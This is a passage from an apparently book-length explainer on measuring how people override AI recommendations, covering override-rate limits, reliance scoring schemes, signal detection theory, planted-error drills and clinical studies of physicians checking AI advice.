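The gain is negative once *O* exceeds 2*e*, so an override rate above 2 × (100% − AI accuracy) always lowers accuracy, however skilled the person is. This limit is 60% for an AI that is 70% accurate, 20% for one that is 90% accurate and 2% for one that is 99% accurate. At the limit, even a person who corrected every AI error would only break even.

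There is no matching minimum override rate. Someone who overrides a single recommendation all year can improve on the AI if that override is correct. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that expecting people to improve on a very accurate AI may be unrealistic if they don't know how accurate it is, since they can easily override too often.

We can also use the ceiling in reverse, to work out how often a system would have to be wrong for people's overrides to make sense. Inpatient prescribers in the Saudi data overrode 93.6% of their medication alerts. If we treat each alert as a yes-or-no recommendation, those overrides could have matched or beaten the accuracy of obeying every alert only if at least 46.8% of the alerts were wrong. Medication alerts may well be wrong that often, but someone has to review them to find out.

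All of this counts every error equally. If following a wrong recommendation costs L_f and overriding a right one costs L_o, as in the threshold rule, the overrides save

(correct overrides × L_f) − (wrong overrides × L_o)

per case, and the ceiling becomes *e* × (1 + L_f / L_o). For a 99% accurate AI, it rises from 2% to 10% when following a wrong recommendation is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. For a 90% accurate AI it rises to 100%, so no override rate is too high to be useful in principle. A team can therefore lose accuracy through its overrides and still do good, for instance by sending many healthy patients for a second scan in order to catch a few cancers. An evaluator should set the two losses before looking at the results, or it will be tempting to choose losses that flatter the team.

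### More than two options

In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. A doctor choosing between four diagnoses can reject a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. The override is still correct in the sense used here, because the recommendation was wrong, but the patient still has the wrong diagnosis. The identity then needs a small change:

team accuracy − AI accuracy = errors replaced by the right answer − right answers replaced by errors

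Overrides that replace one error with another don't appear on the right-hand side. The ceiling still holds because these cases count among the AI's errors but don't improve accuracy.

Totals are no longer enough to fill in the table. Suppose an AI gets seven diagnoses out of ten right and two doctors each override three. One rejects all three wrong diagnoses but finds the right replacement only once. The other rejects two wrong diagnoses, replaces both correctly, and also rejects a diagnosis that was right. Both end up with 80% of the diagnoses correct. The first doctor is excellent at spotting the AI's mistakes but poor at diagnosis, and would probably benefit from a specialist to call. The second needs to get better at recognising when the AI is right. To see the difference, the evaluator has to score each case twice, once for whether the recommendation was wrong and once for whether the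 replacement was right.

Quantities such as drug doses or loan amounts need a different measure, because an answer can be more or less wrong. The simplest is whether the override moved the figure closer to the correct one, and by how much.

### Adding the person's first answer

The four cells leave out what the person would have decided alone. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of it, or may have been going to make the same mistake without it. Researchers can separate the two possibilities with a sequential experiment, which records the doctor's answer before showing the AI's recommendation.

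*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers score overrides when the right answer is known. The person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The review describes three ways to label them. The table adds the cell each combination belongs to in a yes-or-no task.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cell | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
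|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct adherence | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong override | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong adherence | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
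| Right | Right | Right | Correct adherence | Appropriate | Not classified | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong adherence | Over-reliance | Not classified | Detrimental reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong override | Under-reliance | Not classified | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correct override | Appropriate | Not classified | Beneficial under-reliance |

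For example, a radiologist and an AI might each judge whether an X-ray shows a fracture. In the top four rows they disagree, so one of them must be right. If the AI is right, the radiologist may switch to its answer or keep her wrong one. If she is right, she may keep her answer or switch to the AI's wrong one.

In the bottom four rows, she and the AI agree. She usually keeps her answer, and both are right or both are wrong. If she instead drops an answer that the AI has just confirmed, she may have clicked the wrong button, or something in the AI's explanation may have made her look at the X-ray again.

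Researchers turn these combinations into several scores. Two of them ignore whether anybody was right:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's / all decisions

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / decisions where the person first disagreed

The agreement fraction is 100% minus the override rate. The switch fraction is the quantity *s* in the earlier formula for the override rate. Two more scores do take account of who was right. Schemmer and colleagues introduced them in 2023, and Raees and Papangelis describe them as the core of the appropriateness view:

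relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI is wrong. A perfect user would score 100% on both.

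A hypothetical example shows how the scores behave. Three radiologists, Dev, Elsa and Finn, read the same 100 X-rays. Alone, each gets 70 right, and the AI gets 80 right. Each radiologist and the AI are both right on 60 X-rays and both wrong on 10. Only the AI is right on 20, and only the radiologist is right on 10. Nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Dev switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where only the AI is right and in 5 of the 10 where only he is right. Elsa always switches when she and the AI disagree, and Finn never does.

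| | Dev | Elsa | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Switch fraction | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | 75% | 100% | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% | 70% |

Elsa and Finn each get a perfect score on one of the two relative measures without exercising any judgment, so a study that reports only one measure can be badly misleading. Dev and Elsa are both 80% accurate, but Dev catches five of the AI's errors and adds five of his own. He has some ability to spot errors, which training might improve. Elsa's answers after seeing the AI's don't show whether she could spot its errors.

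### Where the three views part

The views disagree most about cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake. The traditional view calls this over-reliance because the person followed a wrong recommendation. The appropriateness view excludes these cases because the person would have made the same mistake without any advice. According to Raees and Papangelis, Schemmer and colleagues object that the traditional view can't distinguish people who judge the advice well from people who happen to agree with it.

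Dev's over-reliance score can be 75%, 50% or 17%, depending on the formula. The AI was wrong on 20 X-rays, and he ended up agreeing with it on 15 of them, or 75%. If we count only the 10 of those 20 where he was right at first, the figure is 50%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides right answers abandoned for wrong advice by all initial disagreements, which gives 5 out of 30, or 17%. A reader who sees one of these percentages called "over-reliance" in an abstract can't tell which formula was used.

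The 75% figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants Dev to act as a safeguard, because a missed fracture is just as bad for the patient even if Dev would have missed it alone. The 50% figure is better for a trainer who wants to know whether Dev gives way too easily, because it leaves out the mistakes he shares with the AI, which are a problem with his radiology. The 17% figure is hard to use for either purpose, because it would fall if the AI corrected more of Dev's own mistakes, even if he gave way to its errors just as often.

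The appropriateness view has drawbacks too. It discards 70 of the 100 X-rays, including ten on which the final answer was wrong. It also assumes that advice has no effect when it matches the person's own answer. But a radiologist who is unsure of her answer may stop looking once the AI confirms it, and if both are wrong, this view does not count the harm.

The dominance view keeps all eight combinations and distinguishes good from bad influence of the technology on the user. Its labels can be confusing. When a person replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one, the label is "beneficial over-reliance", even though the person was right to switch. "Over-reliance" here seems to mean only that the person deferred to the AI, but in most of the field it means following wrong advice. An evaluator who uses the dominance view would therefore do better to report the combinations without the labels.

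### Who the evidence comes from

Raees and Papangelis started with 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance from behaviour. Ten used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Sixteen of the studies reported the accuracy of final decisions. Thirteen reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, which suggests researchers have worried more about people who follow AI too readily.

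Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers recruited online. The tasks included classifying birds, solving mazes and judging hotel reviews, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Novices are a reasonable choice for testing whether a measure works, and the average study had about 309 participants, which would be hard to match with surgeons. But a crowd worker classifying birds for a small fee has little information that the AI lacks, little to lose, and often no reason to think they know better than the AI. All three affect how often people override, so applying a typical over-reliance rate from these studies to a hospital would be risky.

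### Clinicians who ignored good advice

*Calibrating Reliance*, by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, provides some of the missing evidence about professionals. It combines results from six diagnostic settings and more than 300 medical professionals. Twelve radiologists read knee MRI scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, and 21 medical professionals interpreted heart recordings (ECGs). The other 274 took part in three endoscopy studies, on bleeding risk, inflammatory lesions and the severity of ulcerative colitis. In five of the six settings, the AI was right 78–80% of the time.

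Everyone gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 6. They then saw the AI's opinion and gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating. Cabitza and colleagues used the answers to calculate a single score for appropriate reliance. Writing R for right and W for wrong, in the order first answer, advice, final answer, the formula is

appropriate reliance = (WRR + RWR + WWR + WWW with lower confidence + RRR with higher confidence) / all cases

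The first three terms cover cases where a person accepted the AI's correction, resisted a wrong one, or found the right answer after both the person and the AI had been wrong. The confidence terms are meant to cover the cases that the appropriateness view discards. If a doctor and the AI make the same mistake but the doctor becomes less sure of her answer, she gets some credit. If both are right, she gets credit only if the AI's agreement makes her more confident.

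The pooled score was 28%, with a range from 17% for ECGs to 39% for spinal X-rays. Cabitza and colleagues' proposed scale rates 28% as "poor", but the formula makes low scores almost inevitable. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and a doctor gets every diagnosis right, is fully confident from the start and never changes her mind. She scores 20%, barely above "insufficient", because she earns credit only for resisting the AI's errors. A doctor who was right but hesitant would score higher. The score might help to compare two versions of the same system with similar users, but it doesn't measure the percentage of decisions that people handled well.

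The gain in accuracy is easier to interpret, although the paper gives two figures for it. The figure in the abstract is 2 percentage points, while the pooled estimate in the results is 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1). Both compare the clinicians' final answers with their own first answers, so they don't show whether the clinicians improved on the AI, which is what the four-cell identity measures. Accuracy rose even in the two settings where the AI was less accurate than the average clinician (spinal X-rays and colitis), because a less accurate AI can still be right about some cases that a clinician gets wrong.

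Cabitza and colleagues call it misuse when a clinician gives up a right answer for wrong advice, and disuse when a clinician keeps a wrong answer in spite of right advice. Their most useful finding is that clinicians were more prone to disuse than to misuse in all six settings. When the AI contradicted them, clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time. If they had been right, the pooled odds of accepting the wrong advice were about a fifth of the odds of resisting it. If they had been wrong, the odds of keeping the mistake were nearly twice the odds of accepting the AI's correction. Spinal X-rays were the only setting where clinicians who had been wrong accepted the correction more often than not. Accuracy also rose most there, by 9.4 points, but that result rests on seven specialists and 12 images.

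The odds compare what clinicians did within each kind of disagreement, so the result can't be explained by the fact that an AI that is right 80% of the time creates more chances for disuse than for misuse. A more serious concern is that all the clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more stubborn than clinicians who see the AI's opinion first. The results also varied a lot between settings, and no real patient depended on the answers. The study is therefore good evidence that professionals can under-rely on a fairly accurate AI, but weaker evidence that under-reliance is the main problem on a hospital ward. It also shows why a study that measures only over-reliance could miss most of what goes wrong.

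### Planting errors at work

The researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen the cases. At work, the right answer may take months to emerge, and a good AI makes so few errors that it could take years to collect enough of them. One solution is for the organisation to insert a wrong recommendation on purpose and record whether anybody rejects it. This exercise, a reliance drill, is much like the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own staff.

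Suppose a hospital's AI proposes doses and a pharmacist reviews them. Once every few hundred prescriptions, the safety team replaces the AI's dose with one that is clearly too high for the patient's kidneys. If the pharmacist rejects it, she learns that it was a drill. If she approves it, the software blocks the order, shows her the correct dose and records a miss. After enough drills, the hospital can estimate the share of such errors that its pharmacists catch, known as the hit rate.

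A high hit rate doesn't mean much by itself, because a pharmacist who rejected every dose would catch every planted error. The hospital also needs recommendations it knows to be correct, so it can count wrong overrides. It could have two senior pharmacists check a random sample of ordinary recommendations without seeing what the original pharmacist decided. It should keep drills out of its ordinary accuracy figures, or it will credit staff with correcting errors the AI never made.

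Planted errors may not resemble real ones. A safety team will tend to invent obvious mistakes, while a real AI may fail in ways that look sensible. Staff who learn what planted errors look like may also watch for those and pay less attention to everything else. The best remedy is to reuse real errors that the same system has made, though these are still a biased sample because they include only errors that somebody noticed. The share of planted errors that people catch is therefore more likely to overstate their ability to catch real ones than to understate it. A poor result is more informative than a good one, because people who miss obvious planted errors will probably miss subtle real ones too.

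A planted error could also reach a patient. If pharmacists miss 30% of 1,000 planted errors, and the block fails once in every 100 misses, three patients will be exposed to a wrong dose that the hospital created. This would be hard to justify if the dose were dangerous. The hospital can reduce the risk by planting only errors that would do little harm if they got through, testing the block before the first drill, and excluding emergencies and patients who are already unstable. It could also run the drills on copies of old cases, where nobody can be hurt. But staff would usually know they were being tested, so the hospital would learn how well they check the AI's work when they are trying, which may be much better than how well they check it on a busy afternoon.

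Drills may also change the vigilance they are meant to measure. We can estimate this effect with the earlier rule for how strong a cue must be to justify an override. With equal losses and an AI that is right 99% of the time, the required strength is 99. If the safety team replaces 5% of recommendations with errors, only about 94% of the recommendations the pharmacist sees are correct, and the required strength falls to about 16. A pharmacist who responds sensibly to the drills will therefore reject more real recommendations, most of them correct. With one drill per 1,000 recommendations, the required strength falls only to about 90, so her behaviour should hardly change.

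Rare drills produce little data, though. A pharmacist who checks 50 recommendations a day would meet about a dozen drills a year at that rate. Even after 20 drills, a pharmacist who caught 16 would have a measured hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. The hospital could pool a whole department's results to judge the checking process, but it shouldn't rank individuals on so few cases.

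Some organisations may welcome extra vigilance, since staff who expect drills may also catch more real errors. If they do, the drills are changing performance as well as measuring it, and the hit rate may not stay the same if the drills stop. To estimate this effect, an organisation could introduce drills in some randomly chosen departments first, then compare how often staff in each group override ordinary recommendations and how often those overrides are right.

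Staff are likely to resent drills that feel like traps. Managers can reduce this by announcing the programme but not the dates, explaining each planted error immediately afterwards, and promising not to discipline anyone for a miss. The promise also protects the measurement, because a pharmacist who fears punishment for a miss has a reason to reject anything slightly unusual, which would raise her hit rate and delay many patients' medicine.

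## Spotting errors versus being ready to override

Suppose Grace, a hospital pharmacist, catches 66% of the errors planted in drills and rejects 6.7% of the correct doses in a check of ordinary prescriptions. After her manager tells her to be more careful, she catches 80% of the errors but also rejects 14.5% of the correct doses. Her colleague Hugo starts with the same figures and takes a course on kidney disease. He then catches 80% of the errors too, but still rejects only 6.7% of the correct doses.

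Hugo has become better at recognising the AI's errors. Grace has become more willing to override, so she now acts on doubts she used to let pass, and some of those doubts are justified. A hospital that looked only at the drills would give them equal credit.

### Signal detection theory

Researchers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s, partly to study how well radar operators could tell aircraft from noise. A nervous operator reports more aircraft than a calm one and raises more false alarms, even if both can read the screen equally well. The theory separates what operators can see from how readily they report it. To apply it to overrides, we treat a wrong recommendation as the aircraft and use two rates:

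hit rate (H) = wrong recommendations overridden / all wrong recommendations

false-override rate (F) = correct recommendations overridden / all correct recommendations

The theory assumes that each recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, represented as a number. Wrong recommendations tend to arouse more suspicion than correct ones, but the amounts overlap because some correct doses look odd and some wrong ones look normal. In the standard version, suspicion follows one bell curve for correct recommendations and another with the same spread for wrong ones. The reviewer overrides whenever suspicion exceeds a fixed threshold.

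Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The threshold is a separate quantity, equal to −z(F) when measured from the centre of the curve for correct recommendations.

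Grace's d′ was 1.9 both before her manager's warning (0.4 + 1.5) and after it (0.84 + 1.06), but her threshold fell from 1.5 to 1.06. Hugo's threshold stayed at 1.5 while his d′ rose to 2.3. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 overrides correct and wrong recommendations equally often. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 who saw one correct and one wrong recommendation side by side would pick out the wrong one about 91% of the time.

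These figures depend on the assumptions. If a reviewer's threshold varies, d′ comes out too low. Suppose Grace catches 80% of errors and rejects 14.5% of correct doses in the morning, but catches 27% and rejects 0.6% in the afternoon. Her d′ is 1.9 in both halves, but her pooled figures give a d′ of only 1.5. The same thing happens when an analyst pools data from reviewers who override readily and reviewers who rarely do, so it is better to calculate d′ for each person and then average.

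If the two curves have different spreads, d′ changes when the threshold moves, so we can't use it to compare a bold reviewer with a cautious one. An evaluator can test for this by asking reviewers how confident they are that each recommendation is wrong, then calculating H and F using each confidence level in turn as the threshold for overriding. If the spreads are equal, a plot of z(H) against z(F) should be a straight line with a slope of 1.

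Small samples are a more common problem. A pharmacist who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could have a d′ anywhere from 1.8 to 3.2, even if we knew her false-override rate was exactly 5%. If she catches all 20, the formula gives an infinite d′, so analysts usually add half a case to each count.

### A good reviewer who misses most errors

The override rate depends on H, F and the AI's accuracy, *a*:

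override rate = (1 − *a*)H + *a*F

In a yes-or-no task, the same three quantities determine how often the final decision is right:

team accuracy = *a*(1 − F) + (1 − *a*)H

If we treat each dose as a yes-or-no decision and the AI is right 90% of the time, Grace's override rate rose from 13% to 21% after the warning, and her team's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 85.0%. She now does more harm than good by this measure, since the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time. Hugo's override rate rose only to 14%, and his team's accuracy rose to 92.0%. Because the formula includes the AI's accuracy, *a*, the override rate can also change when *a* does, even if the reviewer stays the same.

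How ready should Grace be to override? With equal losses and a 90% accurate AI, the rule given earlier requires evidence that is nine times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right. On the scale of suspicion, that corresponds to a threshold of

d′/2 + ln(9)/d′ = 0.95 + 1.16 = 2.11

The third row of the table shows the result, along with what would happen if she kept her d′ of 1.9 but used other thresholds.

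| Threshold | Hit rate | False-override rate | Override rate | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | 80% | 14.5% | 21.0% | 85.0% |
| 1.50 | 66% | 6.7% | 12.6% | 90.5% |
| 2.11 | 42% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 92.6% |
| 2.50 | 27% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 92.2% |
| 3.00 | 14% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 91.2% |

At her best threshold, Grace misses most of the AI's errors. Of 1,000 recommendations, 100 are wrong, and she misses 58 of them. She also rejects 16 of the 900 correct ones.

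She could miss 58 errors even while paying attention, because correct recommendations are nine times as common as wrong ones. Suppose a recommendation arouses the level of suspicion that a wrong one typically does. That level is about six times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right, but the chance that this recommendation is wrong is still only about 40%. If she rejected every recommendation that aroused that level of suspicion, about six out of ten of those overrides would be wrong. She could catch more errors without losing accuracy only if she had more information, such as another test result, or more time with each chart.

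With a 90% accurate AI and equal losses, anyone with a d′ below about 2.1 who uses the best threshold will miss more than half of the AI's errors. As the AI improves, the best threshold changes so that they miss an even larger share. If the AI were right 99% of the time, Grace's best threshold would let her catch only 7% of its errors. She would add about three right decisions in every 10,000, which may not be a good use of a pharmacist's time.

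However, assuming that both mistakes are equally bad is a poor choice when the error is an overdose. If missing an error is nine times as bad as rejecting a correct dose, Grace's best threshold falls to 0.95. She should then catch 83% of the errors, though she will also reject 17% of the correct doses. A hit rate of 42% would be a problem in that hospital, but the first thing to check is whether anyone had told her how bad a missed error was.

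Negligence would be more likely to show up as a low d′. A pharmacist who approves doses without reading the chart can't catch 42% of the errors unless she also rejects about 42% of the correct doses. A fair test would compare her d′ on a normal shift with her d′ when she has plenty of time. If it is much lower on a normal shift, either she is skimming or the hospital is giving her too many prescriptions to check, and we can't tell which from d′.

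### Measuring the two failures in lost performance

A d′ of 1.9 shows how well someone tells errors from correct recommendations, but not how much better the team could have done. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman, separates similar failures and measures how much each one reduces performance.

Earlier experiments gave contradictory evidence about whether people rely on AI too little or too much. Teams of people and AI often did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should have relied on the AI more. But when researchers looked at individual decisions, they found that most of the lost performance came from over-reliance, where people accepted the AI's wrong recommendations.

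The framework needs a first answer from the person and treats the final decision as a choice between that answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, the same quantity as the switch fraction in the previous section. Guo and colleagues then compare four scores, which can be in accuracy, money or any other payoff:

- The rational baseline, R∅, is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI and always following the person's first answer.
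- The rational benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff.
- The mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best that this ideal decision-maker could do if forced to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person.
- Behavioural performance, B, is the real person's score.

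The difference Δ = R − R∅ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. The two losses are fractions of it:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

For example, the three radiologists from the previous section disagreed with the AI on 30 of 100 X-rays, and the AI was right on 20 of those. Suppose 12 of the disagreements involved patients with metal implants, and the radiologists were right on eight of them. On the other 18, the AI was right on 16. An ideal decision-maker who could see no other pattern would trust the radiologists on patients with implants and the AI on everyone else, and so get 24 of the 30 disagreements right. Together with the 60 X-rays that both the radiologists and the AI got right, that gives a benchmark of 84%. The baseline, from always following the AI, is 80%.

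| | Dev | Elsa | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Actual accuracy (B) | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Best accuracy at that reliance level (Rᵐ) | 83.3% | 80% | 70% |
| Reliance loss | 17% | 100% | 350% |
| Discrimination loss | 83% | 0% | 0% |

Dev and Elsa are equally accurate for different reasons. Dev follows the AI about as often as he should (the ideal level is 60%), but in the wrong cases, so he needs to learn about implants. Elsa always follows the AI and needs to override it sometimes. Her discrimination loss is zero because she makes the same choice in every case, so it doesn't show that she can tell which cases to override.

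Dev overrode 5 of the AI's 20 wrong readings and 5 of its 80 correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.9. Elsa never overrode, so her d′ is undefined. Finn ignored the AI completely, but his own readings were often right, so he rejected wrong recommendations more often than correct ones and still has a d′ of about 0.7. A person can therefore have a positive d′ entirely from knowing the subject, without any insight into when the AI fails.

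d′ is easier to calculate because it doesn't require first answers, so a hospital could estimate it from an ordinary log and a sample of checked recommendations. Unlike d′, the framework shows whether a failure is worth fixing. If neither the person nor the AI has useful information, every reliance level gives an equally poor score, and even a large departure from the ideal level makes almost no difference.

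The hardest part of the framework is estimating the rational benchmark. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews or legal questions, researchers can't tell from the data what an ideal decision-maker should have believed about each one. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating the sample as if it were the whole population. In the radiology example, the ideal decision-maker would then be right in all 30 disagreements, raising the benchmark from 84% to 90%. They calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases. Their main results use the upper bound, which probably makes people look worse than they are, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

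Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more than they should have, but the reliance loss was very small. Nearly all the lost performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would have improved their performance little. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help users see where the AI is likely to fail.

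Another reanalysis covers Lai and Tan's experiment, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Telling people how accurate the AI was produced a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of the words behind its answer, and the reliance loss was similar. This is surprising under signal detection theory, because a single accuracy figure should shift people's threshold without helping them tell which recommendations are wrong. The AI was also so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. Δ was therefore small, and dividing by a small Δ makes modest differences in performance look large.

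In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. So answering first may stop people from following the AI too readily without helping them recognise its mistakes. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a change meant to reduce one loss will probably also affect the other.

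### How often experts catch errors

Most of those participants were not experts. In a 2026 preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, 225 physicians received AI advice on written cases in neurocritical care (intensive care for conditions such as brain injuries and strokes). Some of the advice was deliberately steered towards a harmful choice. Hudes reports in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* that physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the advice was steered this way, compared with 2.0% when it was aligned. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

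If every harmful decision meant that the physician had followed the advice, the hit rate was about 51%. This is much higher than two in 225 because a physician who simply prefers something else can reject a bad treatment without suspecting that someone has tampered with the AI.

We can't calculate d′ from these figures because the 2.0% is not a false-override rate. A physician could reject good advice and still choose a harmless treatment. If the physicians overrode 2% of the good advice, their d′ was about 2.1, and if they overrode 20%, it was about 0.9. At 2.1, they would be good at spotting harmful advice but reluctant to override it, while at 0.9 they would have trouble spotting it and would need a different remedy.

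Other studies also find that physicians miss many errors, but the available results have similar gaps. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the erroneous replies that an AI had drafted to patients' messages. That is a hit rate of about a third, but the summary does not give the rate at which they changed drafts that were already fine. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose chatbot suggestions contained planted errors still did significantly worse than those with error-free suggestions, so the course evidently didn't fully protect them. The main outcome was a combined score for diagnostic reasoning, so we can't calculate H or F from it.

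Some of the mistakes might also have happened without the AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an experiment in which physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice, either with an AI's help or without any outside diagnostic aid. The unassisted consultations show how often physicians make mistakes on their own, and an evaluator can blame the AI only for mistakes beyond that rate. The neurocritical-care preprint uses aligned advice as its comparison, so it doesn't show how often physicians would have chosen the harmful treatment with no advice.

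Specialists can also do well when the advice is poor. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult decisions about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have chosen it 31.8% of the time. To do 24.5 points better, they must have replaced at least 36% of the poor recommendations with the best treatment. They probably rejected more, since some overrides will have led to another inferior treatment.

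These results don't show that sepsis specialists are better at spotting errors than neurocritical care physicians. A physician needs much less evidence to justify an override when more than two-thirds of recommendations are poor than when nearly all are good. The preprint also used deliberately harmful advice, whereas the sepsis system's errors were not planted. Comparing the groups' skill would require H and F for both, measured on errors of similar difficulty.

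### Obvious errors and subtle ones

A single d′ treats all of an AI's errors as if they came from the same distribution. Suppose an AI that proposes drug doses makes two kinds of mistake, misplacing decimal points and overlooking drug interactions. A pharmacist rejects 5% of correct doses and catches 95% of the decimal errors but only 20% of the missed interactions. If decimal errors make up 60% of the total, her overall hit rate is 65% and her d′ is 2.0. Calculated separately, her d′ is 3.3 for decimal errors and 0.8 for interactions. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure might rely on her to catch interactions, even though she misses most of them.

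Calculating d′ separately for each type and severity of error prevents many trivial catches from hiding a few dangerous misses. It also allows the losses to differ by type. For example, a pharmacist may be right to override the AI over a suspected fatal drug interaction but not over an equally likely rounding error.

Errors also vary in how easily anyone can predict them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI checked 1,918 AI-written sentences for factual accuracy. It was right 87.7% of the time, while human raters working alone averaged 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Those sentences made up 15% of the total but accounted for nearly half of the AI's errors.

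A reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 on both groups of sentences and equal losses would, at the best threshold for each group, catch about 77% of the errors where the AI was unsure and 36% where it was confident. An evaluator who saw only the hit rates might think she was better at spotting errors where the AI was unsure, but her d′ is the same for both groups, and she was right to override more readily when the AI was unsure. When Jain and colleagues used the human majority's verdicts for the 280 uncertain sentences and kept the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. They also found that raters relied too much on the AI when shown its explanation, confidence and verdict together, so displaying a confidence figure doesn't guarantee that people will adjust their threshold sensibly.

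Correct recommendations don't have error types, so when d′ is split by type of error, it isn't clear which false-override rate belongs with which hit rate. The best solution is to group recommendations by something the reviewer can see beforehand. For missed interactions, the evaluator could use the false-override rate among patients who take several drugs. Splitting also leaves less data for each type. If 20 drills are divided equally among four types of error, each type gets five, and a pharmacist who catches four of the five could have a true hit rate anywhere from 28% to 99%. A department will usually have to pool several people's results for each type of error and accept that differences in their thresholds will slightly lower the estimate of d′.

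*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's answer can't always be sorted into right or wrong, because it can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. Evaluators can sometimes deal with partly correct answers by scoring smaller pieces. Jain and colleagues rated single sentences instead of whole responses because the truth of each one was easier to establish. But if a user rejects a chatbot's advice to change careers, there may be no correct answer to compare the decision with, and then H, F and d′ are undefined.

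## Judging overrides by expert review: medication alerts

When a doctor overrides a drug alert, there is also no known correct answer to check the decision against. But the patient's chart records much of what the doctor could have known at the time, so other clinicians can read it and judge whether the override was reasonable.

The alert usually appears as the doctor enters an order. The prescribing software compares the order with the patient's allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function, and warns her if it finds a conflict. She can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by continuing with the order as written. A pharmacist or nurse may still stop the drug before the patient takes it.

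Most of these alerts come from fixed rules that people wrote, not from models that learned from data. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes one at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that suggests a thyroid test if a patient has taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year and has not had a thyroid test in the past year. A learned model reaches its advice differently, but the doctor still has to decide whether the advice fits her patient. Reviewers can judge her decision in the same way for both kinds of system, because they need only the advice, the chart and a record of what she did.

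Drug alerts are unusual in that they appear only after a doctor has written an order, and only if the software finds a problem with it. Every alert therefore conflicts with the doctor's order, and the override rate is the share of alerts after which doctors keep their original order.

Patient harm is a poor way to judge individual overrides, because most bad overrides probably hurt nobody and patients on the right dose can still react badly. If 1% of patients came to harm after a bad override and 0.5% after a good one, a hospital would need about 4,700 overrides of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somebody would first have to read the charts to sort the good overrides from the bad.

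### Similar override rates, opposite verdicts

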